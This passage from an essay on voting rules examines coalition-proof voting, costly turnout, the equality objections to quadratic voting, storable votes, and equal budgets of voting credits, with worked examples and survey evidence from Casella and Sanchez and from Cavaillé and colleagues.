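Bierbrauer and Hellwig require a rule to treat everyone alike, to make honesty best whatever people believe about one another, and to leave no group able to gain by coordinating false reports. They count only agreements that wouldn't themselves collapse because some members wanted to betray the others. The only rules that pass are voting rules. Everyone must pay the same amount, P_1 if the group builds the pool and P_0 if it doesn't. The decision can then depend only on

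the number of people whose value exceeds P_1 − P_0

If two sets of reports led to the same decision but required different payments, people could coordinate on the cheaper set. If the decision depended on how strongly people reported feeling, either those who gained from the pool or those who lost from it could exaggerate together.

The requirement about beliefs is essential. If people's stakes are correlated, each person can infer something about others' stakes from her own. A designer who knew exactly what people believed could offer them bets that only an honest person would accept, and use these to reach the efficient decision. When the correlation is weak, the bets have to be enormous, and a small mistake about beliefs would make the scheme fail.

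Resistance to agreements costs money. Suppose a pool would cost ten people 4 each. Three of them value it at 10, and each of the other seven values it at either 3 or nothing. The pool is worth building if at least four of the seven value it at 3, but all seven would vote against it regardless, so a vote can't show whether it is worth building. The group could charge everyone 1.1 if it rejects the pool, so that people who value it at 3 would rather build it. Their votes would then distinguish them from people who value it at nothing, but the group would waste 11 every time it rejected the pool.

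Bierbrauer and Hellwig also assume that people who make an agreement can't pay each other. They think that if such payments were possible, voting rules would probably no longer always pass the test, which fits what happens when parties buy votes. A headcount resists exaggeration better than the pivot mechanism does, but it still needs some protection against bribery.

### Turnout as a signal of intensity

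If voting takes some effort, voters can show how much they care by turning out, without paying anyone. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) proves a version of the conjecture that voluntary turnout brings majority rule closer to the welfare criterion in two-candidate elections.

In their model, each citizen knows how much she cares about the result and what voting would cost her in time and trouble. She votes if

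cost < stake × chance that her vote changes the result

A person with twice the stake will accept twice the cost. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, turnout on each side is therefore proportional to its average stake, and

votes for A / votes for B = (total stake of A's side / total stake of B's side) × (chance that a vote for A matters / chance that a vote for B matters)

The last ratio favours whichever side is behind, because the trailing side is more likely to be one vote short than one vote ahead. This narrows the gap but can't reverse it. Suppose A's side had more at stake but expected fewer votes. A vote for A would then be more likely to matter, so both ratios on the right would be above one and A's side would have to expect more votes, which contradicts the assumption.

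In a large electorate, the chance of changing the result is close to zero, so only people who find voting very little burden vote. Any smooth distribution of burdens is roughly even over such a small range, provided that some people's burdens are close to zero. The side with more welfare at stake therefore almost certainly wins. For example, 10% of citizens would almost certainly beat the other 90% if they cared more than nine times as much. Only simple majority rule has this property. If A needs two-thirds of the votes, the election in effect gives the welfare of B's supporters four times the weight of A's, because B needs only half as many votes as A and a vote for B is more likely to change the result, which brings out more of B's supporters.

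Voluntary turnout has benefits in other models. In *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010) found that a cost of voting can raise welfare by keeping people with weak preferences at home, if there are enough of them and the average stake is high. *Linear Voting Rules* (2019) proves that, when voting costs are small, voluntary participation improves on some rules that would be best if everyone had to vote.

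The 2012 result depends on several assumptions. In the published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015) showed that the side with less at stake can win if certain conditions on the distributions fail. The model also predicts that only a tiny share of a large electorate will vote, whereas in real elections many people vote from duty or habit, which may have little to do with their stake. If half of each side in the park vote turned out for such reasons, the opponents would start 500 votes ahead. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, a supporter's $100 stake would justify only 10 cents' worth of effort, so the supporters might not make up the difference.

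### When voting costs the poor more

Krishna and Morgan assume that the cost of voting has nothing to do with which side people are on or how much they care. This is doubtful when an issue is polarised by wealth. Let h be the frequency of people with almost no cost of voting in a group (strictly, the density of costs at zero, with costs measured in welfare). Their argument still works if h differs between the sides, but A now leads if

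h_A × total stake of A's side > h_B × total stake of B's side

Suppose 60% of citizens are poor and support A, 40% are rich and support B, and everyone has the same welfare at stake. A should win by 60 to 40. But if very low voting costs are half as common among the poor as among the rich, A's 60 is halved to 30 and B wins by 40 to 30.

How much h differs between people depends on what they give up to vote. If they pay a bus fare, the teacher loses more welfare than the surgeon. The loss is proportional to b_i, so h is proportional to 1/b_i. Turnout then weights each stake u_i by 1/b_i, which gives u_i / b_i, or willingness to pay. An election with free ballots would then choose the same side as a market that followed the efficiency criterion.

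If voting instead takes an hour of free time that is worth the same welfare to the teacher and the surgeon, h is the same for both and the original result holds. With logarithmic welfare, it also holds if they lose an hour's pay and pay is proportional to wealth, because this reduces their welfare equally, as the 1% tax did. In practice, voting may be a greater burden for poor people, who are more likely to lack a car or a job they can leave for an hour without losing pay. These differences largely cancel out when both sides of an issue have a similar mix of rich and poor people.

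*Class Bias in Voter Turnout, Representation, and Income Inequality*, by Franko, Kelly and Witko, describes turnout in the United States as low and increasingly biased towards the wealthy. We would expect this pattern if voting were harder for poor people, but it doesn't prove that voting is harder for them, since they may also expect less from politics.

Compulsory voting would remove the bias, but people who hardly care would count as much as everyone else. Krasa and Polborn (2005) found that too few people vote in large electorates, and that a subsidy to voters could produce the efficient choice at almost no cost per person. A subsidy would bring in poor people who can't afford to vote, but it would also attract people with little at stake. Both policies would therefore make turnout depend less on wealth, but also less on how much people care.

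### What equal treatment costs

The theorems in favour of equal votes assume that people look alike in advance. If some people predictably have more at stake, equal votes reduce welfare. In Azrieli's extreme case, only one of 10,000 voters has a stake. She would get her way about 50.4% of the time under a headcount, compared with 100% if she decided alone. A headcount therefore loses 99% of the gain over a coin toss that she would get by deciding alone.

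The loss is much smaller in ordinary cases, especially when people tend to agree. In the example with average stakes of 3, 1 and 1, raising each person's chance of favouring the proposal from 50% to 90% cuts the loss from a sixth to about 4%, because the person with the largest stake is then rarely outvoted. Azrieli proved that the loss from equal votes grows as this chance gets closer to one half, provided that everyone has the same chance of favouring a proposal and each person's average stake is the same whether they are for or against it.

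A group can sometimes avoid much of this loss without using payments or giving anyone extra votes. Azrieli and colleagues show that an anonymous rule that uses people's reports of how much they care can do better than any majority rule in groups of three or more, but never in groups of two.

Suppose a homeowners' association with three members votes on a renovation. Two members are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100, and the third is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. The voting rule can't depend on who casts which vote. The best majority rule requires all three to vote yes, because with a lower threshold the risk of overruling someone who would lose 100 is too high. All three favor the renovation one time in eight and together gain 21 when they do, so the expected benefit is 21/8, or about 2.6.

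Now let the members report a value of −100, −1, 1 or 10, and approve the renovation only if the three reports are:

- all positive, or
- 10, 10 and −1, or
- 1, 1 and −100, or
- −100, −100 and −100.

If everyone is honest, the last two combinations never occur. The association renovates whenever both high-stakes members would gain 10, whatever the third member wants. This happens one time in four and yields 20 on average, so the expected benefit is 5, nearly twice as much as before.

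The two strange combinations remove the reward for lying. Suppose the third member would lose 1 but reports −100 to stop the renovation. This stops it if both other members report 10, but causes it if both report −100. These two cases are equally likely, so the chance of approval is one in four whatever she reports. Each of the other two members faces an even chance of approval after any positive report and no chance after a negative one, so neither can gain by exaggerating. The rule gives more influence to the members with more at stake without anyone having to identify them.

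This rule works only because the members know exactly how likely each value is. If the two high-stakes members were slightly more likely to gain 10 than to lose 100, the third member could lower the chance of approval by reporting −100. Azrieli and colleagues show that an adjusted rule still beats majority voting when the probabilities change a little, but the designer has to know the new probabilities. If honest reporting must be each member's best choice whatever the others report, the advantage over majority voting disappears. The members would also have to accept a rule under which the renovation goes ahead when all three report that they would lose 100.

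## The equality case for one person, one vote

Other defenders of one person, one vote hold that a society owes its members an equal say even if this makes some decisions worse. On this view, the residents who voted down the park had a right to as much say as their neighbours, although they cared much less about the outcome.

### A claim to be consulted

The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher developed this view in a 2017 discussion of quadratic voting. They start from the fact that citizens disagree about questions such as abortion and war, and that the state enforces the answer on everyone. No procedure can simply select the more just option, because people also disagree about which option that is. Laurence and Sher conclude that the procedure itself has to be fair, and they propose a legitimacy requirement for major public decisions:

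- Citizens have a say in the decision.
- They have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome.

Drawing lots between the options would treat everyone equally but give nobody a say. The second condition concerns opportunity, so people who could have voted but didn't have no complaint. Laurence and Sher call their formulation provisional and don't claim that it always outweighs welfare.

They illustrate it with two nations that go to war in the same circumstances and for equally good reasons. One nation decides democratically, while an authoritarian government decides for the other. People in the second nation can complain that nobody consulted them, but a citizen of the first who rightly opposed the war can't. One could reply that the complaint is really about welfare, because democracies make better decisions in the long run. That would be a reason to prefer living in the first nation,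 but it doesn't explain what was wrong with how the second nation decided on this war.

The example supports the first condition much better than the second, because it compares having a say with having none. Everyone would still have a say in a country that gave surgeons three votes and teachers one.

Laurence and Sher's argument for equality relies more on an analogy with ownership. Suppose you and I own a boat together, and you say I should let you do what you like with it because you care about it more. I can agree that you care more and still refuse, because the boat is as much mine as yours. Laurence and Sher think citizens have a similar equal claim on major public decisions.

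The analogy explains why caring more doesn't entitle anyone to decide alone, but it doesn't rule out payment. I could sell you my half of the boat without being wronged. On this analogy, quadratic voting for money looks worse than a vote market in one respect. In a vote market, each citizen starts with a vote and can refuse to sell it. Under quadratic voting she starts with none, and her neighbours can outvote her and leave her with a share of the proceeds that she never agreed to accept.

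The equality view also conflicts with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to give people power in proportion to their stakes. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Vote Markets, Democracy and Relational Egalitarianism*, points out that people who will die soon often have less to gain or lose from a decision than people who will live with it for decades. If votes were weighted by stakes, people's votes would often count for less as they neared death, which few of us would accept. He suggests that we should respect citizens as people with views about what to do, and having a view, unlike having a stake, is not a matter of degree.

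### When a price on votes is fair

Laurence and Sher don't object to all payments for votes. If Ann and Bob are equally wealthy and Ann buys more votes because she cares more, she will have more influence on the decision. But Bob has no complaint, because he could have bought as many votes at about the same sacrifice and preferred to keep his money.

When wealth is unequal, the same sacrifice doesn't buy everyone the same influence. Suppose n votes cost n² dollars, and a teacher with $100,000 and a surgeon with $1,000,000 each spend 0.1% of their wealth on votes. If welfare is logarithmic in wealth, they give up the same amount of welfare, but the teacher gets 10 votes for $100 and the surgeon gets about 32 for $1,000. At a flat price the surgeon would get ten times as many votes as the teacher, so the squared price reduces her advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

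Laurence and Sher also consider an extreme case. If a majority rule let one group vote and excluded another, the excluded citizens would clearly have a complaint. Suppose instead that the society uses quadratic voting, and that the first group is rich and the second is poor. As the gap in wealth grows, the poor eventually can't afford to vote at all, which is essentially the same as excluding them. They conclude that the problem exists at every level of inequality and gets worse as inequality grows.

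In a large electorate votes would cost very little, so few people would be unable to pay. But the rich could still buy far more votes than the poor. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, someone with $1 billion could buy 1,000 times as many votes as someone with $1,000 for the same sacrifice. Charging people a share of their income or wealth would meet much of this objection, which therefore applies mainly to selling votes to everyone at the same dollar price.

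### What is wrong with selling influence

Critics of vote buying raise at least three objections: it lets the rich dominate the poor, it corrupts the judgement of people who sell their votes, and it insults citizens by giving some of them a lower standing.

The economist James Tobin is often cited for the complaint about domination. In 1970 he introduced the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that certain goods, such as healthcare and education, should be distributed more equally than income. According to Dimand (2003), Tobin wanted in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* to combine cash payments to the poor with equal distribution of some essentials outside the market. Votes differ from these essentials because they give people power over one another. Lippert-Rasmussen lists Tobin among the writers who, like Debra Satz, object that vote markets favour the rich.

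In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer described fourteen "blocked exchanges", things that people in the United States can't buy and sell. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blog summary of the book, lists human beings, criminal justice, exemption from jury duty, and political power among them. The block on political power covers both citizens' votes and officials' decisions. Walzer worried less about unequal wealth than about wealth getting people everything else as well. For example, he could accept that a rich woman owns a yacht and still object if her money let her decide whether the town builds a marina.

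A list of what one society forbids can't show that the society is right to forbid it. Swedish law, after all, once tied local votes to taxable income. But the worry about money turning into power doesn't depend on the list. Voters decide on taxes, schools and property law, which affect who becomes rich. If wealth buys votes, rich people can use those votes to protect the advantages that let them buy votes. This objection applies to both vote markets and quadratic voting, but only when wealth is unequal.

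The complaint about corrupted judgement can arise even when wealth is equal. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines three campers, Seller, Upright and Buyer, who have enough material to make either fishing rods or bows. Seller and Upright prefer rods and Buyer prefers bows. Buyer pays Seller a small sum to vote for bows, which then win by two to one. Upright still seems to have a complaint even if all three had the same chance to buy and sell votes, and even if Seller is the richest.

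In Lippert-Rasmussen's example, three campers vote on whether to make rods or bows. Two prefer rods, but Buyer pays one of them, Seller, to vote for bows, so the group makes bows even though nobody has changed their mind. Lippert-Rasmussen separates the question of which tools to make from the question of which vote Seller would rather cast when he is offered money. Seller still thinks rods would be better, and his vote shows only that he would rather vote for bows and be paid than vote for rods and get nothing. Buyer considers Seller's opinion only because it affects how much he has to pay, not because he thinks it should count.

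Lippert-Rasmussen admits that the argument won't convince anyone who sees nothing wrong in this story. The argument also doesn't apply to quadratic voting, because people who buy votes from the state use them to support the option they prefer. Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing clearly wrong with giving the campers equal sums of money that they can spend only on influencing group decisions.

He also considers what would follow if everyone agreed to allow a vote market. If votes were for sale when they made that agreement, a person could reasonably refuse to be bound by it. If votes weren't for sale, the market's authority depends on a decision made without a vote market. This suggests that voting without payment is more fundamental, though it doesn't show that a vote market would be wrong.

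The third complaint is that unequal votes lower some people's standing, whatever effect those votes have on decisions. As Lippert-Rasmussen describes it, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's argument for democracy starts from the idea that we have reason to avoid relations of superiority and inferiority, apart from any further harm they cause. This matters especially in politics because the state uses force to carry out its decisions. Citizens don't relate as equals when some have more opportunity than others to influence those decisions. A rich minority with extra votes would have a higher standing than everyone else, even if it used those votes wisely and generously.

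The classicist Josiah Ober reached a similar conclusion from Greek history. Athenian democracy gave each citizen's vote equal weight regardless of property, although women and slaves had no vote. In *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences* (2017), Ober argued that quadratic voting conflicts with the equal respect that democracies owe their citizens, and warned that this could lead to civil strife.

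Posner and Weyl, in *Quadratic voting and the public good*, reply that formal equality often hides real inequality. "Separate but equal" was formally egalitarian but had very unequal results. Affirmative action treats people differently but can show a greater commitment to equality. These examples show that a rule can be equal on paper without treating people with respect, but they don't justify giving the rich more influence, because affirmative action is meant to help people who are already at a disadvantage.

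Ober also argued that citizens have the same interest in matters such as national defence, so there are no differences in intensity to measure. Posner and Weyl answer that people disagree about when violence is justified and how dangerous other countries are. They seem right, but this doesn't weaken Laurence and Sher's case, which starts from disagreement rather than shared interests.

### Why treat public decisions differently?

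Capitalist democracies give citizens equal political rights but very unequal incomes. The economist Arthur Okun called this a "double standard" in *Rights and Dollars* (2016), a reissued chapter. In correspondence with Laurence and Sher, Weyl asked whether it makes sense to separate the two so sharply. Most people accept that houses and cars go to those who will pay for them, and they deal with unfairness by redistributing income. Weyl saw no basic difference between these goods and public goods such as parks, apart from the technical one that many people use a public good together.

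Laurence and Sher answer that they want everyone to have equal authority to make decisions, including decisions about how to distribute everything else. They aren't asking for public goods to be distributed equally. Citizens with equal votes could let markets allocate most goods and accept large differences in wealth because they think the benefits are worth it. A poor person then has more reason to accept the result, because she had the same chance as anyone else to change the rules. If wealth also buys votes, the rich have more say over whether their own advantages continue.

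This is a good answer to Weyl, and it makes one supposed advantage of quadratic voting, its stability, look worrying. Posner and Weyl argue that voters wouldn't replace the system with a less efficient one, because the people who would lose from a return to majority rule would outbid those who would gain. But a poor citizen who thinks selling votes is unfair could then end the practice only by helping to outbid its supporters.

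The answer is less persuasive for small decisions, since the legitimacy requirement covers only major ones and Laurence and Sher don't say exactly which decisions count as major. Posner and Weyl themselves suggest that priced votes might suit local public goods and zoning even if they don't suit redistribution or constitutional design. Someone who accepts the legitimacy requirement could therefore still let a town use quadratic voting to decide on a park.

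Posner and Weyl also think that keeping money out of public decisions is a "false egalitarianism" that shrinks the public sphere. If rich people can't buy votes for better streets, they will spend their money on luxury cars and drive them over potholes. The very poor often don't vote anyway, and quadratic voting would at least give them money from people who do, which they could spend on food and clothing.

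These arguments may show that priced votes would make people better off, but they don't show that anyone was entitled to take away an equal say. A co-owner of a boat can object to losing control of it even if he gets some money in return. Laurence and Sher don't treat the equal claim as absolute, so a large enough benefit might outweigh it. But the refund may be small compared with the loss, as it was for Carla.

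Another objection is that insisting on equality can reduce total political participation. In *Political Quality*, Estlund (2009) argues that we should accept unequal influence if it increases political input overall, because the quality of democratic procedures and their outcomes also matters. This argument is more convincing for public debate than for voting. Everyone may learn something if a rich person pays for lectures on the park, but if she buys 30 extra votes, everyone else's votes count for less.

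The same distinction applies to an argument from freedom. Posner and Weyl quote the economist Albert Hirschman's remark that one person, one vote guarantees everyone a minimum share in public decisions but also sets a maximum. They compare buying votes to free speech, which lets people choose how strongly to express their opinions. But listeners can hear a passionate speech and still vote the other way, whereas extra votes can override them. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, likewise argues that deliberation and decision call for different principles of equality. A society can therefore let some people speak more than others without giving them more votes.

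### The taboo on vote buying

Posner and Weyl expected many readers to react to paid votes with disbelief. They think the taboo on buying votes makes sense under ordinary majority rule, where the practice would favour the rich and give too much influence to people with the strongest preferences. In their view, quadratic voting doesn't have these effects, so the reason for the taboo no longer applies. They would still ban private sales of votes, since a buyer could avoid the rising price of each extra vote by paying other people to buy a few cheap votes each.

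Posner and Weyl compare the taboo on buying votes to the ban on selling human organs. Satz opposes organ markets because she believes they harm the poor, whereas Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to help the poor compared with the present system. They conclude that each ban has to be judged on its own merits.

That is reasonable, but it answers only some of the complaints. Quadratic voting avoids the problem with Buyer and Seller because people who buy votes from the state still vote for what they want. The squared price also makes it very expensive for one person to buy a whole election. But the surgeon still gets about three times as many votes as the teacher for the same sacrifice, so the complaints about domination and standing remain.

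Posner and Weyl also use the example of companies, where the law lets investors buy votes. They infer that no basic moral principle forbids buying votes. They see voting as a procedure that helps a group make decisions that benefit its members, so they think buying votes should be allowed if it makes the group better off.

Lippert-Rasmussen replies that a company isn't an association of equals. Investors who own more shares already have more votes, and they mostly joined to make money, so buying votes doesn't deprive anyone of equal standing they were entitled to expect. In a political community, each member should have an equal say, and nobody can get more votes by acquiring other citizens. The example of companies shows that selling votes isn't wrong everywhere, but it can't show that a country should be run like a company, because the two sides disagree about whether citizens have equal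 claims.

### Minorities that always lose

Equal votes don't always give people equal influence. Suppose a village has nine voters, and five always vote together while the other four always oppose them. Any one of the five could change the result by switching sides, but none of the four could, so the minority has no real opportunity to influence the outcome.

Laurence and Sher accept that this raises doubts about majority rule. They answer by asking which rule a society should adopt at the start, when it has to choose one that will last. Majority rule will sometimes produce lasting minorities, but it doesn't single out any particular group in advance. Priced votes would permanently disadvantage the poor, who already have less power in other areas of life. Laurence and Sher conclude that replacing majority rule with priced votes can't improve equality of opportunity.

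The equality case is a strong objection to selling votes for money, but a weaker defence of majority rule. A religious or ethnic minority may already know when a constitution is written that it will be outvoted for generations, and a voting rule that doesn't mention the group won't help it much. Posner and Weyl add that a majority can vote to take away a minority's right to vote, whereas quadratic voting would give the minority a way to resist. But a minority needs enough money to outbid a majority, so one that is poor as well as small may lose under both systems.

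Minorities could get more influence without anyone paying for votes. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, used data from California residents on four proposals prepared for the 2016 ballot to test two systems that let people concentrate their votes on the issues they care about most. Minorities won some decisions under both systems, and measured total welfare was higher than under majority voting. Laurence and Sher think quadratic voting with equal budgets of artificial currency is promising for a similar reason. Two people who jointly own several things can agree that each will have more control over the ones they care about most, while both keep an equal claim to the whole collection.

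## The case for equal budgets of voting credits

If votes are sold for money, a rich person can buy more of them than a poor person at the same sacrifice. This equality objection is much weaker if the state gives everyone the same number of voting credits that can buy only votes. Posner and Weyl prefer real money but offer credits as a fallback.

When votes cost money, a voter weighs each extra vote against other things she could buy, so her marginal utility of money, b_i, affects how many votes she wants. With credits, she gives up only votes on other issues, so b_i no longer matters. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) concludes that equal credits completely remove the difference in wealth between voters. That holds only if people can't sell their credits. Even then, rich people could still pay for campaigns to influence how others spend theirs.

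The group must also vote on at least two issues. If the town votes only on the park, credits have no other use, so everyone spends all of them and the result is the same as a headcount.

### Three voters and two issues

Suppose Dina, Omar and Leo each have 100 credits to spend on votes about a bus route and a swimming pool. As when votes are bought with money, v votes on a proposal cost v² credits, so a person can cast ten votes on one proposal or seven on each. The table shows how much welfare each person would gain or lose from each proposal and how they vote.

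| | Stake in the bus route | Votes | Stake in the pool | Votes | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | +9 | 9 for | +4 | 4 for | 97 |
| Omar | −4 | 4 against | +9 | 9 for | 97 |
| Leo | −4 | 4 against | −9 | 9 against | 97 |

The bus route would lose a headcount two to one, even though Dina would gain 9 from it and the other two would lose only 8 in total. With credits, it would pass by nine votes to eight. The pool would pass under both rules.

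The votes match the stakes because each person assumes that an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on either issue. Casella and Sanchez give the algebra, which they credit to Weyl. With 100 credits, a voter's best choice is

votes on an issue = 10 × stake in that issue / √(sum of her squared stakes)

For Dina this gives 9.1 votes on the bus route and 4.1 on the pool, which she rounds down to whole votes.

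If the voters know more about each other, they may vote differently. Leo loses on both issues in the table. If he knew that the pool would pass whatever he did, he would move credits to the bus route, where six votes against instead of four would block it. That would lower total welfare by 1. Casella and Macé write that nobody has rigorously analysed how people would vote in equilibrium when they spend credits on several issues. They know that the chance of changing the result isn't constant, but think voters may not notice the difference. That seems more likely in a large electorate than in a committee of three.

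### Storable votes

Economists considered similar schemes long before quadratic voting. In 1973 Dennis Mueller suggested giving each voter 1,000 points to divide among several yes-or-no decisions. Laine re-examined the scheme in 1977 and rejected it because the results depended too much on how voters thought extra points would affect their chances.

Alessandra Casella revived the idea in 2005 as "storable votes". A committee member gets one vote for each decision but can save some of them and cast several on a later decision that matters more to her. If the decisions take place at the same time, she divides her votes among them.

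With storable votes, each extra vote on an issue uses no more of a person's budget than the last, so people tend to concentrate their votes. If Dina, Omar and Leo each had two storable votes and put both on the issue they cared about most, the bus route would pass by two to nothing. The vote on the pool would be tied because Dina would have no votes left for it, even though the pool would raise total welfare by 4. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so the first takes one credit and the tenth takes 19.

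In a large electorate, a voter generally does best to put all her storable votes on one issue. Casella and Gelman (2008) therefore studied a simpler version for referendums, in which everyone casts one ordinary vote on each proposal and adds a single bonus vote wherever they like. According to Casella and Macé, Casella and Gelman found that the bonus vote raises expected welfare under several assumptions about voters' preferences.

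The size of the gain depends on how much stakes vary. In a large, evenly balanced electorate with stakes spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a headcount achieves about 87% of the possible gain over a coin toss. With four such proposals and independent stakes across them, giving each voter a bonus vote equal to one ordinary vote raises this to about 92%. Quadratic voting with credits raises it to about 97%, if voters treat every vote as equally likely to matter.

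Storable votes can also help a minority that loses every time. Suppose the village where five voters always outvote the other four has two issues to decide, and everyone has two votes. If the four put all their votes on one issue while the five split theirs evenly, the four win that issue by eight votes to five. The majority can stop this only by guessing which issue the four have chosen and moving votes there. Casella and Macé point out that trading votes with other people wouldn't help such a minority, because someone who loses on every issue has no vote worth trading.

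A bonus vote is useful mainly if it helps minorities win when their victory would raise total welfare. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) tested this with field data in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*. When the minority's preferences were especially strong, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and its victories raised total welfare 85–95% of the time. When both sides cared equally, the effect was smaller and less consistent, but still positive on balance.

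### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein's method of linking decisions is designed to be fully efficient when there are very many decisions. Suppose a committee faces 100 similar decisions, and its designer knows that each member typically has a large stake in 20 of them. Each member must report a large stake in exactly 20 decisions and a small one in the other 80. If she exaggerates her stake in a decision that hardly affects her, she has to understate her stake in one that matters to her.

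The designer has to know how often large stakes occur. The proof also assumes that stakes are independent across people and decisions, and that each person's stakes follow the same pattern from one decision to the next. Casella and Macé admire the result but don't think it is meant for practical use. Storable votes and credits are meant only to do better than majority voting, without the designer having to know anything about the distribution of stakes.

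### What credits can't compare

Credits show how much a person cares about one issue relative to another. They don't show how much she cares relative to somebody else.

Suppose Omar and Leo both depend heavily on public services, so all their stakes are ten times as large as in the table. Each would lose 40 from the bus route and gain or lose 90 from the pool. They would still divide their credits the same way, because the ratio between their stakes would be unchanged. The bus route would still pass by nine votes to eight, although it would now lower total welfare by 71.

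Because everyone gets the same number of credits, someone deeply affected by every issue has no more influence than someone mildly affected by every issue. Quadratic voting with credits therefore follows the welfare criterion only if people's overall stakes are about the same size (strictly, if the sums of their squared stakes are similar). This is more likely when a ballot covers many unrelated issues, because a person with a large stake in one may have a small stake in the next. It is less likely if some people depend more than others on nearly everything the government does. Poor people may well be among them, in which case equal credits would give too little weight to their welfare.

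One reply is that everyone's overall stake ought to count equally. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended a related view called relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's welfare to run from 0 to 1 before adding it up. They proved that only this method satisfies a certain set of axioms. People who think citizens have an equal claim to influence may also see equal budgets as an advantage. But this standard differs from the welfare criterion, under which a person who stands to lose ten times as much should count for ten times as much.

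### Agendas and agreements

Because people divide a fixed budget, whoever chooses the issues can change the results. Suppose an official wants to stop the bus route and adds a proposal to close a clinic that only Dina uses. She would lose 9 if it closed, as much as she would gain from the bus. If she splits her credits equally between the two proposals, she can cast at most seven votes on each, and the bus route fails by eight to seven. The clinic stays open, but the official only wanted to stop the bus route. If Dina had known that nobody else would vote to close the clinic, she could have protected it with a single vote.

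The official could also hold a separate vote on the bus route, with its own budget of credits. Everyone would then spend all 100 credits on that vote, and the route would fail by 20 votes to 10.

When a group decides issues in sequence, the person who sets the order may also try to make others use up their votes early. Casella and Macé report that Casella studied two models of agenda control under storable votes, and that the agenda setter gained in both but the other voters' losses weren't large. The voters in these models expected the manipulation and allowed for it, which real voters might find harder.

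Quadratic prices also reward agreements between voters. Suppose two people are on the same side of two issues, but one cares only about the first and the other only about the second. Voting separately, each casts ten votes on their own issue. If they agree to split their credits evenly, each can cast seven votes on each issue, giving their side 14 votes per issue instead of ten. Casella and Macé compare this to legislators trading votes and note that nobody has yet analysed it precisely. Storable votes don't create this incentive, since splitting them doesn't produce more votes.

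### The California test

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked about four proposals that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot:

- allowing bilingual teaching in public schools
- requiring police to check immigration status and report undocumented immigrants
- making teachers wait five years for tenure instead of two
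- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects costing over $2 billion.

Respondents first said how they would vote on each of four proposals, then divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure welfare. After they excluded people who failed an attention check or made unusable choices, 306 respondents had one bonus vote to cast and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group chose between casting four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each, or one weighted 2. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposal that passed.

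Neither system changed the result on any of the four proposals. In the bonus-vote group, the immigration proposal lost the headcount by 129 to 125, although its supporters had given it 4,340 points and its opponents only 3,468. The bonus votes should have corrected this, but they widened the opponents' lead from 4 votes to 11 (181 to 170).

One survey is a small test, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from each group's responses. They repeated this under four assumptions about how people used their votes, ranging from respondents' actual choices to the votes that theory recommends. The table shows averages across the four assumptions. "Possible gain" is the improvement over a coin toss that the group would get if the side with more points always won.

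| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one issue | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible gain under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |
| Elections with a minority win in which inequality fell | 73% | 67% |

To measure inequality, Casella and Sanchez added up the points each person gave to the issues their side won, then compared these totals across people. In elections with a minority win, the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, fell by an average of 10% with the bonus vote and 7% with quadratic voting.

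The two columns aren't directly comparable, because majority voting happened to work much better in the quadratic group and left little to improve. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups, majority voting achieved 89% of the possible gain, the bonus vote 94% and quadratic voting 97%. Neither the differences in average welfare nor the average falls in inequality were statistically significant.

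People also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though their own points implied that only 24% should have. Casella and Sanchez found that adding an ordinary vote on every proposal made minority wins rarer, but the share of those wins that lowered welfare fell from 31% to 18%.

The study suggests that ordinary people can use these systems, but it can't test their main weakness. Everyone had 100 points, so the welfare measure is valid only if each person has about the same total at stake. If some respondents cared far more than others about all four proposals, neither the points nor the votes would have shown it.

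### Credits as a survey tool

Researchers have also used credits to measure opinion. Surveys usually ask people how strongly they favour or oppose a policy, and respondents can choose the strongest answer every time. When they have a limited number of credits, they have to choose which issues to spend them on.

In *Who cares?* (2024), Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten tested whether equal budgets of voting credits give better information. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods: an ordinary scale, the same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or 100 credits to spend on votes, with n votes on a policy using n² credits.

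The study then measured respondents' behavior. Respondents could give away part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

Answers given with credits predicted this behaviour more strongly than answers on the ordinary scale. The difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was significantly larger with credits. The difference in the later tasks was at least twice as large with credits, but the samples were smaller and the estimates less precise. The question about importance helped less. It raised the later estimates by at most half, and its improvement over the ordinary scale was never statistically significant.

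Credits also showed differences between people who gave the same answer on the ordinary scale. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women on that scale. With credits, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women, who have more to gain from it.

These results favour credits, but probably by less than the estimates suggest. Many people choose the end of an ordinary scale, while few cast seven votes on one issue, so the credit method compares smaller and more committed groups. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise increased along with the useful information, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. Donations also depend on how much a person needs the money, although writing a letter costs nothing. In the later tasks, the researchers couldn't rule out that credits did no better than the scale with the importance question.

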